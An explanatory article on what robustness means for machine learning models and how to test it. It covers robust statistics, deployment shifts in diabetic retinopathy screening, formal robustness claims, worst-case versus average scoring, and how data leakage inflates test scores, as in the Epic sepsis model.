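# Defining and measuring the robustness of machine learning models

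## What people mean when they call a model robust

In machine learning, robustness is a model's capacity to keep working as intended when something around it changes, such as the data, the equipment, the wording of a request, or the motives of the people who supply the inputs. A model is a function that turns an input (a photograph of an eye, a sentence) into an output (a diagnosis, a reply), and developers produce it by running a training procedure over many past cases. Nearly everyone who builds or buys models wants robust ones, but they mean quite different things by the word. *A.I. Robustness* (Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, 2022) summarised 380 papers on the subject and concluded that the notion is ill-defined. *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran, Beji and colleagues, 2025) found 274 eligible records in healthcare alone.

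### Training, testing and use

Developers usually start with a set of labelled cases, meaning inputs for which someone has recorded the right answer, and split it into training data and test data. They train the model on the training data. After training, they use the test data to measure how well the model does on cases that were not in the training data. Deployment data is the input the model later receives in real use, usually without labels.

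The simplest score is accuracy, the share of cases in which the model's output matches the label. Accuracy is misleading when one label is rare. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports severe eye disease in 3.7% of the photographs that specialists could grade. A model that labelled all of those photographs "not severe" would be 96.3% accurate but would miss every severe case.

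A second score, the AUC ("area under the curve"), avoids this problem. It is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a model gives three diseased eyes the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two healthy eyes 0.7 and 0.3. The diseased eye has the higher score in four of the six diseased-healthy pairs, so the AUC is 4/6, or about 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5, and so does the useless model above, if ties count as half.

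A test score is a guide to future cases only under an assumption, usually that cases are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that training and test cases are drawn separately from one unchanging source. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 test cases right (another invented example). Its measured accuracy is 90%, with a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1000), or just under one percentage point. If deployment cases come from the same source, its accuracy in use should be between about 88% and 92%. Randomly splitting one hospital's archive, with one photograph per patient, makes the assumption nearly true of the training and test sets, but does not make it true of next year's patients or of a clinic with an older camera.

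### The older meaning in statistics

Statisticians have used "robust" in a narrower sense since at least the 1960s. An estimator is a rule for guessing an unknown quantity, such as the typical income in a town, from a sample of data. It is robust if its guess barely changes when the data include a few extreme values or depart slightly from its assumptions, such as that errors follow a bell curve.

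The values 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 have a mean of 4 and a median, or middle value, of 4. If somebody mistypes the 6 as 600, the mean rises to 122.8, while the median is still 4.

The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest share of the observations that must be replaced with arbitrary values to push the estimate arbitrarily far off. For the mean, one bad value is enough, so the breakdown point is 1/5 for the sample 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and 1/n for a sample of n, which shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. The median of the same five values can tolerate two bad ones. If 500 and 600 replace 5 and 6, the median is still 4. If they replace 2 and 3 instead, it rises to 6, which is still one of the original values. A third bad value can push it arbitrarily far, as in 2, 3, 400, 500 and 600, where the median is 400. In large samples the median's breakdown point is one half. No sensible estimator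 can do better, because once most of the data are bad there is no way to tell the bad part from the good.

The median resists outliers, but on clean bell-shaped data it needs roughly 57% more observations than the mean to reach the same precision. Statisticians often compromise with a trimmed mean, which drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest values before averaging. Simon Newcomb's 66 measurements of the speed of light include two stray low readings. Removing them moves the mean from 26.2 to 27.75 (in nanoseconds above a baseline), while the 10% trimmed mean moves only from 27.43 to 27.67.

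In statistics, robustness covers small departures from the assumed distribution as well as gross errors. Statisticians measure the effect of small departures with the influence function, the rate at which an estimate changes as one mixes in a tiny share of data at some value x. As x grows, this rate grows without limit for the mean but stays bounded for the median.

### A robust training procedure and a robust model

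A hospital that has bought a trained model has a different problem. The model's parameters, the numbers set during training, are now fixed, so an outlier can no longer distort them. The hospital wants to know how the model will perform when the inputs come from new patients, cameras and staff.

The statistical idea does carry over to the training procedure, which is a kind of estimator because it takes in data and produces parameters. A tester can mislabel a known share of the training cases, retrain, and compare the two models. *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* (2025) classifies this as development-stage robustness, a category that also covers attackers who add poisoned cases to the training data. It treats deployment-stage robustness as a separate category, in which the model is already trained and problems come from its inputs. Testers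 measure this by changing the inputs while keeping the parameters fixed.

These two properties can conflict. Suppose that 5% of the training photographs come from one dimly lit clinic (an invented case). These photographs are valid data, because they show real patients and the model will be used on more like them. A procedure built to resist outliers may still give them very little weight, much as a trimmed mean discards extreme values. The procedure is then robust in the statistician's sense, but the model it produces may perform worse in dim rooms.

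### What users of a finished model ask

Most often, users want to know whether a model will still perform well when conditions change. The best-documented case is a Google system that checks photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can lead to blindness. *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (MIT Technology Review, 2020) reports that Thailand had around 4.5 million people with diabetes and about 200 retinal specialists, and that patients could wait up to ten weeks for a result. The system was meant to give one in under ten minutes, with more than 90% accuracy.

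Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses in eleven Thai clinics that used the system. They found that the model required better images than busy, under-resourced clinics could always produce. The developers had trained it on high-quality scans and designed it to reject anything below a quality threshold. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and MIT Technology Review reported that the model rejected more than a fifth of the images. Staff told the affected patients to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes the team's first remedy, which kept the model unchanged but had eye specialists review rejected images before anyone had to travel.

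The clinics have become a stock example of a model that was not robust, but the system did well in a trial at nine Thai primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, analysed 7,651 patients and measured an accuracy of 94.7% for sight-threatening disease, against 93.5% for the retina specialists who read the same images. The system caught 91.4% of diseased patients (its sensitivity), against the specialists' 84.8%, and cleared about the same share of healthy patients as they did (its specificity). Yuan and Lee (2022), commenting on the trial in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, wrote that the data support the system's "robustness".

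The two verdicts are compatible because one concerns how often the system is right and the other concerns how often it gives an answer at all. Brant and colleagues later reported both measures for a sample of 4,537 patients from 45 Indian sites where the same system was in routine use. On gradable photographs, its sensitivity for severe disease was 97.0% and its specificity was 96.4%. They kept only images on which all three graders reached a consensus, which probably inflates both figures. But the system called 20.9% of the photographs ungradable, compared with 13.1% for the specialists, and among patients over 60 it called 32.5% ungradable.

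The developers had deliberately set a strict quality threshold to protect the accuracy of the diagnoses. A team can often keep accuracy steady as the light gets worse by rejecting more photographs, so an accuracy figure without the rejection rate is weak evidence of robustness to lighting.

A model can also keep its score while basing its predictions on something that should play no part in them. In 2018, researchers reported that a model for diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays got some of its performance from confounding information, such as marks at the edges of the images, which have nothing to do with the lungs. Relying on such marks doesn't lower the score on test data from the same hospitals and may even raise it. People who call such a model "not robust" object to the basis of its predictions and expect it to do worse at a hospital that marks its films differently.

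Others call a model robust when it withstands deliberate attacks. Self-driving systems, for example, can use optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the scene moves from one video frame to the next. In 2019 researchers showed that a coloured patch placed in the scene could disrupt this estimate. Such a patch is very unlikely to appear by accident, because someone has to search for a pattern that works. An average over ordinary road scenes, even from a long drive, would almost never include one. Much of the research literature calls resistance to deliberate attacks adversarial robustness, while the European Union's AI Act handles them mainly under the separate heading of cybersecurity.

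A further concern with language models is that they may handle the same request differently on different occasions. This can happen when the request is worded differently. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one customer who writes "cancel my subscription" and another who writes "end my plan". An agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks with software tools, should handle both the same way. Results can also vary when the wording is identical, because these models usually pick their words partly at random.

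This also happens outside the laboratory. Bangor University's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* describes a study in which people used chatbots to work out what was wrong in a medical scenario and what to do about it. The chatbots gave very different answers to slightly different questions. They also did much worse with real users than on standard tests, but inconsistency can't explain the whole gap, since users often did not know what information to provide.

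Authors still define robustness differently. Rabanser and colleagues count steadiness across rewordings as robustness, call steadiness across repeated runs "consistency", and leave out attacks. *Robust machine learning* (An, Zhao and Du, 2026) includes noisy data, shifts between datasets or devices, and adversarial inputs. Both usages are acceptable, but a reader who interprets a result from one using the other's definition will misread it. It is safest to check what is supposed to stay steady and what is allowed to change.

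### Two people, one model

Suppose two people ask whether the retinopathy model is robust. One runs a national screening programme and wants to use the model in clinics that have never used it. The clinics will use the cameras they already have, and these can vary widely. *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras*, which used images from Thailand's screening programme, lists seven camera models with resolutions from 2 to 18 megapixels. She needs photographs taken with the clinics' own cameras, by their own nurses, in the rooms where they work, along with specialists' grades for comparison. For each kind of clinic, she then needs to know the share of photographs that the model grades at all and the share of patients with the disease who are referred.

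The other works for an insurer that pays for treatment whenever the model reports severe disease. He worries that a clinic owner might edit photographs before uploading them. The worry is reasonable, because in 2019 researchers described how noise too faint for a person to see could make a classifier label a mole as malignant with high confidence. Her photographs are of little use to him, however many clinics they come from, because nobody was trying to fool the model when they took them. He needs a skilled person to take photographs of healthy eyes and search for small edits that make the model report severe disease, within stated limits on how much the cheat knows about the model and how much of each image he may alter. A few hundred photographs might be enough, and they could all come from one camera.

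## Stating the robustness claim before testing it

Before anyone collects a photograph, the screening programme and the insurer should each write down exactly what they want their test to establish.

Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, define a robustness claim as a statement that a named system will maintain a stated behaviour under stated conditions, with a criterion for deciding whether it did. In their example, an image classifier must keep a minimum accuracy when a tester adds random noise of a stated strength to the test images. Passing this test supports only that claim, so blur, fog and changes of lighting need their own tests.

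Vaguer definitions are hard to test. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, cite a standard that describes robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which no finite test could confirm. They then consider a weaker definition, that small changes in the input should cause only small changes in the output. This doesn't specify which changes count as small, which output matters or how stable it has to be, and the answers depend on what the system is for.

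In engineering, Alderson and Doyle (2010), in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, had already defined robustness with a template sentence whose blanks are a property, a system, a set of perturbations (changes that act on the system) and a measure of invariance. Schwarze, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Structural robustness and vulnerability of networks*, replaced invariance with insensitivity, because nearly every property changes slightly when something disturbs the system.

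Their review shows the problem with leaving the blanks empty. One research team concluded that denser food webs better withstand the loss of species. Another concluded the opposite about networks of species that benefit each other. The two findings look contradictory only if both are read as claims about "robust networks" in general.

### Target, modifier, domain and tolerance

Tamponi and colleagues build on a definition for machine learning that the philosophers Freiesleben and Grote published in 2023. It has four parts.

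The target is what should stay stable. It is usually a performance score, but it can also be a single prediction or an explanation of one. A performance target also needs a specific measure. Tamponi and colleagues contrast a child-safety filter, which should let through very few harmful videos even if it blocks many harmless ones, with a shoplifting detector, whose owner may accept false alarms if it catches most thieves. In either system, plain accuracy could stay level while the more serious kind of error became more common.

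Stability is not always desirable. Freiesleben and Grote mention saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a model's decision. Researchers found that some of these maps hardly depend on the specifics of the model, which is a reason to doubt that they explain it.

The modifier is what changes, such as the camera or the mix of patients. It can also be a choice made during development, such as the training algorithm. It must come before the target in the chain from data to use, or changing it could not affect the target.

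The domain is the range of changes that the claim covers. "Scanners B, C and D" is a more usable domain than "any scanner", which includes scanners that nobody has built. The developer has to limit the domain because every model's performance drops under some conditions.

The tolerance is how far the target may move before the claim counts as false. The right tolerance depends on how serious the consequences of errors are. Freiesleben and Grote would allow less movement in a model that supports clinical decisions than in one that detects emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

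In symbols, the target T is robust to the modifier M over the domain D, with tolerance α, if

for every m in D: d(T, T given do(M) = m) ≤ α

Here d measures the distance between the target's value under baseline conditions and its value after someone has set the modifier to m.

The "do" comes from research on causation and means setting the modifier by intervention, rather than finding cases where it already had that value. Suppose a model has an accuracy of 0.92 in a clinic with camera A and 0.84 in a clinic with camera B. The camera may have caused the drop, but the second clinic may also have older patients, more of whom have cataracts that blur the photographs. To isolate the camera's effect, a nurse could photograph the first clinic's patients with both cameras. If the accuracies are then 0.92 and 0.90, the camera accounts for only two of the eight percentage points, at least for those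 patients.

Some modifiers are easy to change on their own. A tester who adds noise to an image file knows that nothing else about the patient has changed. The hospital is harder to change on its own, because its patients, staff and equipment change with it. A tester can still treat the whole hospital as the modifier, but then can't attribute a drop in performance to the scanner. A robustness claim is about what would happen if the interventions were carried out, so it can be true even if nobody carries them all out.

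### Where the definition gives odd verdicts

The useless model that labels every photograph "not severe" never changes its prediction, so it is perfectly robust to every camera and attack. Its accuracy changes only when the share of severe cases does. It would fall from 96.3% on the Indian photographs to 70% in a referral clinic where 30% of patients have severe disease.

Freiesleben and Grote therefore hold that measuring robustness makes sense only once a model performs adequately under i.i.d. conditions. Tamponi and colleagues also start from a trained and tested system with a known baseline. The formula does not include this requirement, so a written claim should give the baseline figure next to the permitted change.

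Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2021), in *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness*, postulate that robustness and accuracy are separate properties. They accept the odd consequence that a constant classifier always gets the highest possible robustness score.

Their framework starts with a rule Q for altering an input at random, for example by adding noise up to a certain strength. The robustness of a classifier at one input is the probability that the altered input gets the same prediction as the original. To score the whole classifier, they combine these probabilities across inputs, weighting each input by G, which can reflect how common the input is. A function H determines how each probability counts, and can either leave it unchanged or count an input only if its probability is exactly 1.

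Suppose a model's predictions for three equally common photographs stay the same under alteration with probabilities 1, 0.98 and 0.60 (invented figures). The graded score is (1 + 0.98 + 0.60)/3 = 0.86. The strict score is 1/3, because only one photograph's prediction is certain to stay the same. The graded score suits ordinary noise, but the strict score is more relevant against an attacker, who would look for the 2% of alterations that change the second photograph's prediction.

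Tibo and colleagues then relate robustness to accuracy. Suppose a classifier is 92% accurate, and the alteration changes the true answer in 1% of cases and the prediction in 4%. The prediction on an altered case can be wrong only if the original prediction was wrong, the true answer changed or the prediction changed. Accuracy on altered cases is therefore at least 100 − 8 − 1 − 4 = 87%. A constant classifier's prediction never changes, but the bound is still no higher than its original accuracy, which may be low.

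This framework is narrower than Freiesleben and Grote's definition. It covers how classifiers' predictions respond to changes in their inputs, but not explanations or choices made in training. However, it measures the degree of robustness, while their definition only determines whether something is robust.

If the distance d is the absolute difference in accuracy, a model can also fail the test by improving. Suppose baseline accuracy is 0.92, the tolerance is 0.05, and a better scanner raises accuracy to 0.98. The difference is 0.06, so the model fails. The tester can fix this by counting only drops, so that d is the baseline minus the new score, or zero if the new score is higher. This one-sided measure is not strictly a mathematical distance, but it is what most buyers want when the target is accuracy. When the target is an individual patient's risk score, the absolute difference is the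 better choice because a large movement in either direction may be a problem.

A harder problem is that "for every m" treats rare and common conditions alike. One bad scanner makes the claim false whether it supplies half of the photographs or one in a thousand. Freiesleben and Grote intend this. They contrast robustness with uncertainty estimates, which weight each condition by its probability and can therefore look reassuring when a disastrous condition is rare. They add that the probabilities are often unavailable. But a screening programme usually knows how many photographs each scanner supplies, and it would discard useful information by ignoring those numbers.

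### One concept or several

Freiesleben and Grote think the definition shows that robustness is a single concept. Others could say that the word is a loose label for unrelated problems, or that it is another name for a familiar concept such as generalization (good performance on cases outside the training data).

They answer the umbrella view by arguing that the same four parts describe all the main uses of "robustness". The parts cover new cameras, deliberate attacks, unstable explanations, and models that change their own surroundings, as when loan applicants learn what a credit model rewards and adjust their behaviour.

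A sceptic can reply that a form with four blanks will fit almost anything. Alderson and Doyle use their form to describe reliability as robustness to component failures, efficiency as robustness to scarce resources, and evolvability as robustness over long time scales. Fitting the same form is weak evidence that these properties share a cause or a remedy. Schwarze and colleagues point out that notions of robustness that fill the blanks differently need not be correlated. Someone choosing tests therefore needs separate evidence for each claim.

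The dispute over generalization is harder to settle. Freiesleben and Grote reply that i.i.d. generalization concerns a single unchanging source of data, while robustness concerns what happens when the source changes. They also distinguish robustness from extrapolation, in which the inputs may be new but their relation to the labels stays the same. Robustness can also cover changes in that relation. For example, loss of smell was a clear sign of COVID-19 in 2020 but was less common with the variants of 2022.

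Out-of-distribution generalization, meaning good performance on data from a different source, is a stronger alternative to robustness. Freiesleben and Grote object that people who use the term rarely specify the source or the acceptable drop in performance. But a sceptic can specify both, and "This model generalizes to scanners B, C and D with a loss of at most 0.05" is the same prediction as the matching robustness claim. Unlike generalization, robustness can apply to predictions and explanations as well as performance, and it concerns interventions.

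Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, might seem to settle the matter in the sceptic's favour. They proved that a weak form of robustness is both necessary and sufficient for a learning algorithm to generalize. But they use the word for something else. In their sense, an algorithm is robust if one can divide all possible cases into K cells so that any new case has nearly the same loss (a measure of error) as a training case in its cell, with a difference of at most ε. With n i.i.d. training cases, the gap between the average loss on the training data and the expected loss on new data is then at most

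ε + L√((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/p)) / n)

where L is the largest possible loss and p is the chance that the bound fails. With 100 cells, 100,000 training cases, L = 1 and p = 0.05, the second term is about 0.038. The new cases here come from the same source as the training cases. The theorem ties one sense of robustness to i.i.d. generalization, and gives no bound for photographs from a scanner that the training data did not include.

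### Average, worst case or something between

A claim that covers several conditions needs a rule for combining the results. Suppose a model has a baseline accuracy of 0.92 and the tolerance is 0.05, so an accuracy below 0.87 is a failure. The model scores 0.90 on scanner B (70% of cases), 0.88 on scanner C (25%) and 0.74 on scanner D (5%). These figures are invented, and sampling error is assumed to be negligible.

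| Rule for combining the scores | Accuracy | Drop | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, weighted by number of cases | 0.887 | 0.033 | Pass |
| Average, each scanner weighted equally | 0.840 | 0.080 | Fail |
| 90% quantile of the drop | 0.880 | 0.040 | Pass |
| Average over the worst-served 10% of cases | 0.810 | 0.110 | Fail |
| Worst scanner | 0.740 | 0.180 | Fail |
| Worst scanner, with D left out | 0.880 | 0.040 | Pass |

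Freiesleben and Grote's definition requires judging by the worst case, so the claim is false for the domain of scanners B, C and D. The weighted average passes because scanner D supplies so few photographs. If the clinics send 20,000 photographs a year, 1,000 of them come from D. The model gets 260 of those wrong, compared with 80 at its baseline accuracy.

The weighted average also depends on the current mix of scanners. If the programme buys more D scanners and keeps the ratio of B to C the same, the average fails once D supplies more than about 16% of cases.

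Leaving out scanner D turns a failure into a pass without any change to the model. This is legitimate if the programme has taken D out of service or promises not to use the model with it, but not if someone drops D because the result was bad. This risk is a good reason to define the domain before the test.

Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, proposed a rule between the two extremes. They wanted to train models that work in new settings, such as hospitals that supplied no training data. A model that does well on average can do badly in a large share of those settings, they argue, while training for the worst case tends to make a model too conservative. They use a quantile instead. Applied to the drop in accuracy, the q-quantile is the smallest value t for which

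Pr(drop ≤ t) ≥ q

Setting q to 0.5 gives the median condition and setting it to 1 gives the worst case.

In the example, a random case has a 95% chance of coming from B or C, so the 90% quantile of the drop is 0.04. The 95% quantile is also 0.04, but it would jump to 0.18 if D supplied 6% of cases instead of 5%. A tester who uses a quantile should check that such a small change wouldn't alter the verdict.

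Results from three scanners are also weak evidence about a fourth. Eastwood and colleagues allow for unseen conditions by smoothing the observed results into a curve that extends beyond the worst of them. How far the curve extends depends on the smoothing method, so the extension is assumed rather than measured on future scanners.

A quantile does not reflect the size of the drops beyond the cut-off. If accuracy on scanner D fell from 0.74 to 0.30, the 90% quantile would still be 0.04. Conditional value-at-risk, a measure from finance, avoids this by averaging over the whole tail. With D's accuracy at 0.74, half of the worst-served 10% of cases come from D, with a drop of 0.18, and half from C, with a drop of 0.04, so the average is 0.11.

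Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing*, give another reason to use conditional value-at-risk. They studied audits that compare a model's performance across groups defined by several attributes at once, such as sex, race and age. Ten yes-or-no attributes make 1,024 groups. The number of i.i.d. test cases needed to check the largest gap between any group and the average grows in proportion to the number of groups. With their version of conditional value-at-risk, it grows at most with the square root of the number of groups, which is 32 for 1,024 groups. These are growth rates, so 1,024 and 32 are not the numbers of test cases to collect. In exchange, the auditor accepts that the model may do worse on a small share of the groups than on the rest.

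### Why the lowest of many scores misleads

The lowest measured score across several groups tends to understate a model's true worst-case accuracy, because it partly reflects bad luck. In another invented example, a tester measures accuracy in 20 groups of 100 cases each, and the true accuracy is 0.90 in every group. Each measured score has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03, so some groups will score above 0.90 by chance and others below. The expected minimum is about 0.84.

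With a baseline of 0.90 and a tolerance of 0.05, the model will fail about 56% of such tests because at least one group falls below 0.85, even though the claim is true for all 20 groups. With 1,000 cases per group, the expected minimum rises to about 0.88 and a false failure becomes very unlikely.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same problem in several common summaries of group differences, including the gap between the best and worst groups. On average, they exaggerate the true differences, especially when some groups are small. Small groups are common even in large datasets. In a widely used set of income records, some combinations of race and gender contain fewer than 50 people, and many combinations of race and ten-year age band contain only one person.

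Lum and colleagues recommend estimating how much the true scores vary by subtracting the variance that chance would produce from the variance between the observed scores. In the example, chance alone gives each score a variance of 0.0009. The expected variance between the 20 observed scores is also 0.0009, so nothing remains after the subtraction. Researchers usually put an error range on such an estimate by resampling the data many times, but resampling adds its own chance variation, which Lum and colleagues also had to correct for. After they did so on the income records, differences that had looked statistically significant no longer were.

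This gives the overall spread but does not show whether a particular group has a problem. To check, the tester can collect new cases from the lowest-scoring group and measure it again. The second score is a fair estimate because the tester chose the group before collecting the new cases.

### Writing the claim

A sentence in the style of Alderson and Doyle's, with blanks for the baseline, the rule for combining results and the number of cases, would look like this:

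> The [target] of [model and version] is [baseline value] under [baseline conditions]. When a tester sets [modifier] to [each condition in the domain], the [target] will not [fall / change] by more than [tolerance], measured by the [average, quantile or worst case] over [number and source of cases].

The screening programme might complete it as follows, with invented figures:

> Version 3 of the retinopathy model refers 92% of patients with severe disease when trained photographers use scanner A. When the programme's nurses use scanner B, C or D in their clinics, this share will fall by no more than 5 percentage points on any scanner, in a test with 500 patients with severe disease per scanner. An ungradable photograph counts as a missed patient unless the clinic refers the patient anyway.

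The last sentence stops the model from passing by rejecting difficult photographs. The modifier combines the scanner, the nurse and the clinic, so a failure would not show which of them was responsible. The sample would also be hard to collect, because if 3.7% of patients have severe disease, the rate in the Indian photographs, finding 500 of them means screening about 13,500 people per scanner. The programme may have to recruit patients who already have a diagnosis, or accept a smaller sample and a wider margin of error.

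The insurer's version has an individual prediction as its target:

> Version 3 of the retinopathy model labels 300 photographs of healthy eyes from scanner A "not severe". A skilled tester then tries to change each label to "severe" by editing the photograph, changing no pixel by more than 2% of the brightness range and submitting at most 1,000 versions of each photograph. The label will change for no more than 6 of the 300.

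This claim is based on the worst edit for each photograph, with the results counted across photographs. The limits on the tester are part of a threat model, which describes an attacker's goals, knowledge, allowed changes and resources. If the tester finds successful edits for only three photographs, the other 297 may be safe, or the tester may not have searched well enough.

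## Checking whether leakage has inflated the test score

A robustness claim compares a new score with a baseline, so an error in the baseline distorts the comparison. A common source of error is leakage, meaning information that reaches a model or its evaluation but will not be available in real use. Leakage makes the test score too high.

Leakage can exaggerate a drop in accuracy or hide one. Suppose the retinopathy model's true accuracy on new patients is 0.86 with scanner A and 0.85 with scanner B (invented figures). If some of the scanner A test patients also appear in the training data, the baseline score might be 0.92. A tester who then photographs new patients with scanner B would measure a drop of 0.07, and the model would fail a tolerance of 0.05 even though changing the scanner lowered its true accuracy by only 0.01. Now suppose the true accuracy with scanner B is only 0.78, but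 the tester photographs patients from the training data with both scanners. Both scores might then be about 0.92, and the tester would miss the true drop of 0.08.

### How information leaks

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) sorts leakage into three types. In all three, the way researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data creates a relationship between the inputs and the label that does not exist in the population the claim is about.

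Researchers often fail to keep training and test data apart. Some have no test set and score the model on the cases it learned from. Others split the data too late. When a disease is rare, for example, a researcher may oversample, which means copying the diseased cases several times to balance the data. Doing this before the split puts copies of the same case in both the training and test sets. Choosing features using all the data is also a leak, because the choice then depends partly on the test labels.

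Other models use an illegitimate feature. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a model for predicting high blood pressure whose inputs included blood-pressure drugs. A patient who takes these drugs usually has the diagnosis already. Deciding which features are legitimate takes knowledge of the field, so Kapoor and Narayanan ask researchers to justify each choice.

A test set can also come from the wrong population. One tissue-analysis study aimed to predict gene mutations in new patients, but its test set contained other samples from patients in the training set. An autism study left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose.

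This last type overlaps with distribution shift, and earlier work did not count all of it as leakage. Whether the score is inflated depends on what the developer claims. A test set from one hospital is the right one for a claim that the model works at that hospital, and a lower score elsewhere is then a separate finding about robustness. The same test set gives an inflated score if the developer claims that the model works at hospitals in general.

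Kapoor and Narayanan found 22 papers that reported such errors in their own fields, covering 17 fields and 294 affected papers. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 affected papers in 30 fields by May 2024. Both totals include only errors that somebody looked for and found, so they do not give the share of all papers with leakage. Within individual reviews, the share of papers affected ranges from 18 of 122 in neuroimaging to 156 of 171 in law. In AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that the true total is far higher, because systematic searches often find leakage in most of the papers sampled.

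Kapoor and Narayanan also reanalysed research on predicting civil wars. Four papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex models beat logistic regression, a much older statistical method. One team had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, and another had used features that stood in for the outcome. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not do substantively better than logistic regression.

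### How much each kind adds

Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured these effects on 2,047 public datasets. All were tables with a yes-or-no label, and half had no more than about 1,900 rows. For each dataset, Roth ran a correct workflow and a version with a deliberate leak. Both used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the rows into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. Both workflows used the same division, so a difference in AUC should come from the leak.

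| What the leaky workflow does | Average change in AUC |
|---|---|
| Fits scalers and similar preparation steps on all the data | at most +0.005 |
| Uses the test data to decide when to stop training | +0.008 |
| Selects features on all the data, with more than one feature per ten rows | +0.018 |
| Replaces each category with its average label, computed on all the data | +0.021 |
| Splits at random where the data have real dates | +0.023 |
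| Keeps the best of ten configurations by test score | +0.040 |
| Keeps the best of ten random seeds | +0.045 |

Fitting a scaler means computing each feature's average and spread to put all features on a common scale. Doing this before the split, which textbooks warn against, hardly mattered here, because including the test rows barely changes these averages and reveals nothing about the labels. A chain of three such steps even lowered the AUC by 0.007. These results don't show that every preparation step is harmless. Roth lists no experiment on filling in missing values, the step that one of the civil war papers got wrong.

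Choosing a configuration by its test score is more serious. Roth's leaky workflow tried ten configurations of three algorithms and kept the one with the highest test score. Its AUC was on average 0.040 higher than that of a configuration picked at random, and the leak raised the score in 92% of datasets. Part of the increase is a real gain, because some configurations are better than others. Roth estimates that luck explains nearly 90% of the increase with 2,000 rows but only about 10% with 10,000.

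One result casts some doubt on the exact size of the effect. When there is only one configuration to choose from, the two workflows should score the same on average, but the leaky one scored 0.021 lower. Roth attributes this to noise, but the difference is roughly 25 standard errors from zero over 2,047 datasets, so the workflows probably differ in some other way as well.

### The luckiest of ten seeds

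A seed is the number that determines a program's random choices during training. Changing it usually gives a slightly different model with a slightly different score. If ten seeds are equally good and their scores vary independently around the same mean in a bell curve, then

expected best of ten = mean + 1.54σ

where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. With an invented σ of 0.03, the best of the ten is expected to look about 0.046 better than average. A developer whose model typically has an AUC of 0.85 would then expect to report about 0.896. On fresh data the model should fall back to about 0.85. If the fresh data come from a new scanner, the scanner will get the blame. With 100 seeds, the factor is 2.51 and the expected excess is 0.075.

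Roth's 0.045 is close to the figure in this invented example but may not be typical. In a second experiment, on 1,965 datasets, keeping the best of ten seeds added only 0.016 for random forests, which combine many decision trees. It added nothing for logistic regression, which gave the same model whatever the seed. The effect also shrinks with more data, falling from 0.137 with 50 rows to 0.007 with 5,000 in a separate test of sample size.

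### Duplicates and time

Duplicates inflate test scores more for models that can memorize individual cases. Roth copied test rows into the training data and compared six algorithms. With 10% duplication, the effect was most consistent for unrestricted decision trees, which can fit every training case exactly, and least consistent for naive Bayes, which keeps only summary figures for each class. Scores rose by 0.011 more for decision trees than for logistic regression at 5% duplication, and by 0.064 more at 30%. Roth expects neural networks without safeguards against memorizing to be at least as vulnerable as random forests, but did not test any.

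Random splits hide leakage over time because they let a model train on later cases and predict earlier ones. To measure this, Roth compared random splits with splits that always tested on later rows, with training sets of the same size. Random splits scored 0.023 higher on average across 14 datasets with genuine dates. The difference was positive in only eight of them, and the average depended heavily on a few datasets, such as card fraud, where the patterns change. On 92 datasets of currency prices, which should contain no exploitable pattern over time, the difference was −0.006.

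Roth's figures apply to tabular data with two classes. The experiments did not cover images or text, and only one dataset was used to test what happens when related cases, such as several records from one customer, appear in both the training and test data. Deliberate leaks may also differ in size from accidental ones. Roth develops software intended to prevent these errors and designed both the experiments and their internal checks, so an independent replication would help. For a neural network that reads eye photographs, the results suggest what to check first, but a tester can't use them to correct an inflated score.

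### A model that watched the doctors

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, developed a model that estimates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Version 1 updated its score every 20 minutes, and its inputs included antibiotics. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so a high score after the order may be correct without telling them anything new.

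In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported an AUC of 0.63 for Epic's sepsis model over 38,455 hospitalizations, substantially worse than Epic's own figure. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues examined how the score depended on which predictions they counted. They used 77,582 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. For comparison, they built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not doctors' orders.

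| Predictions counted | AUC of version 1 | AUC of the simple model |
|---|---|---|
| All predictions until discharge | 0.87 | not reported |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Also before any order for treatment or testing | 0.47 | 0.51 |

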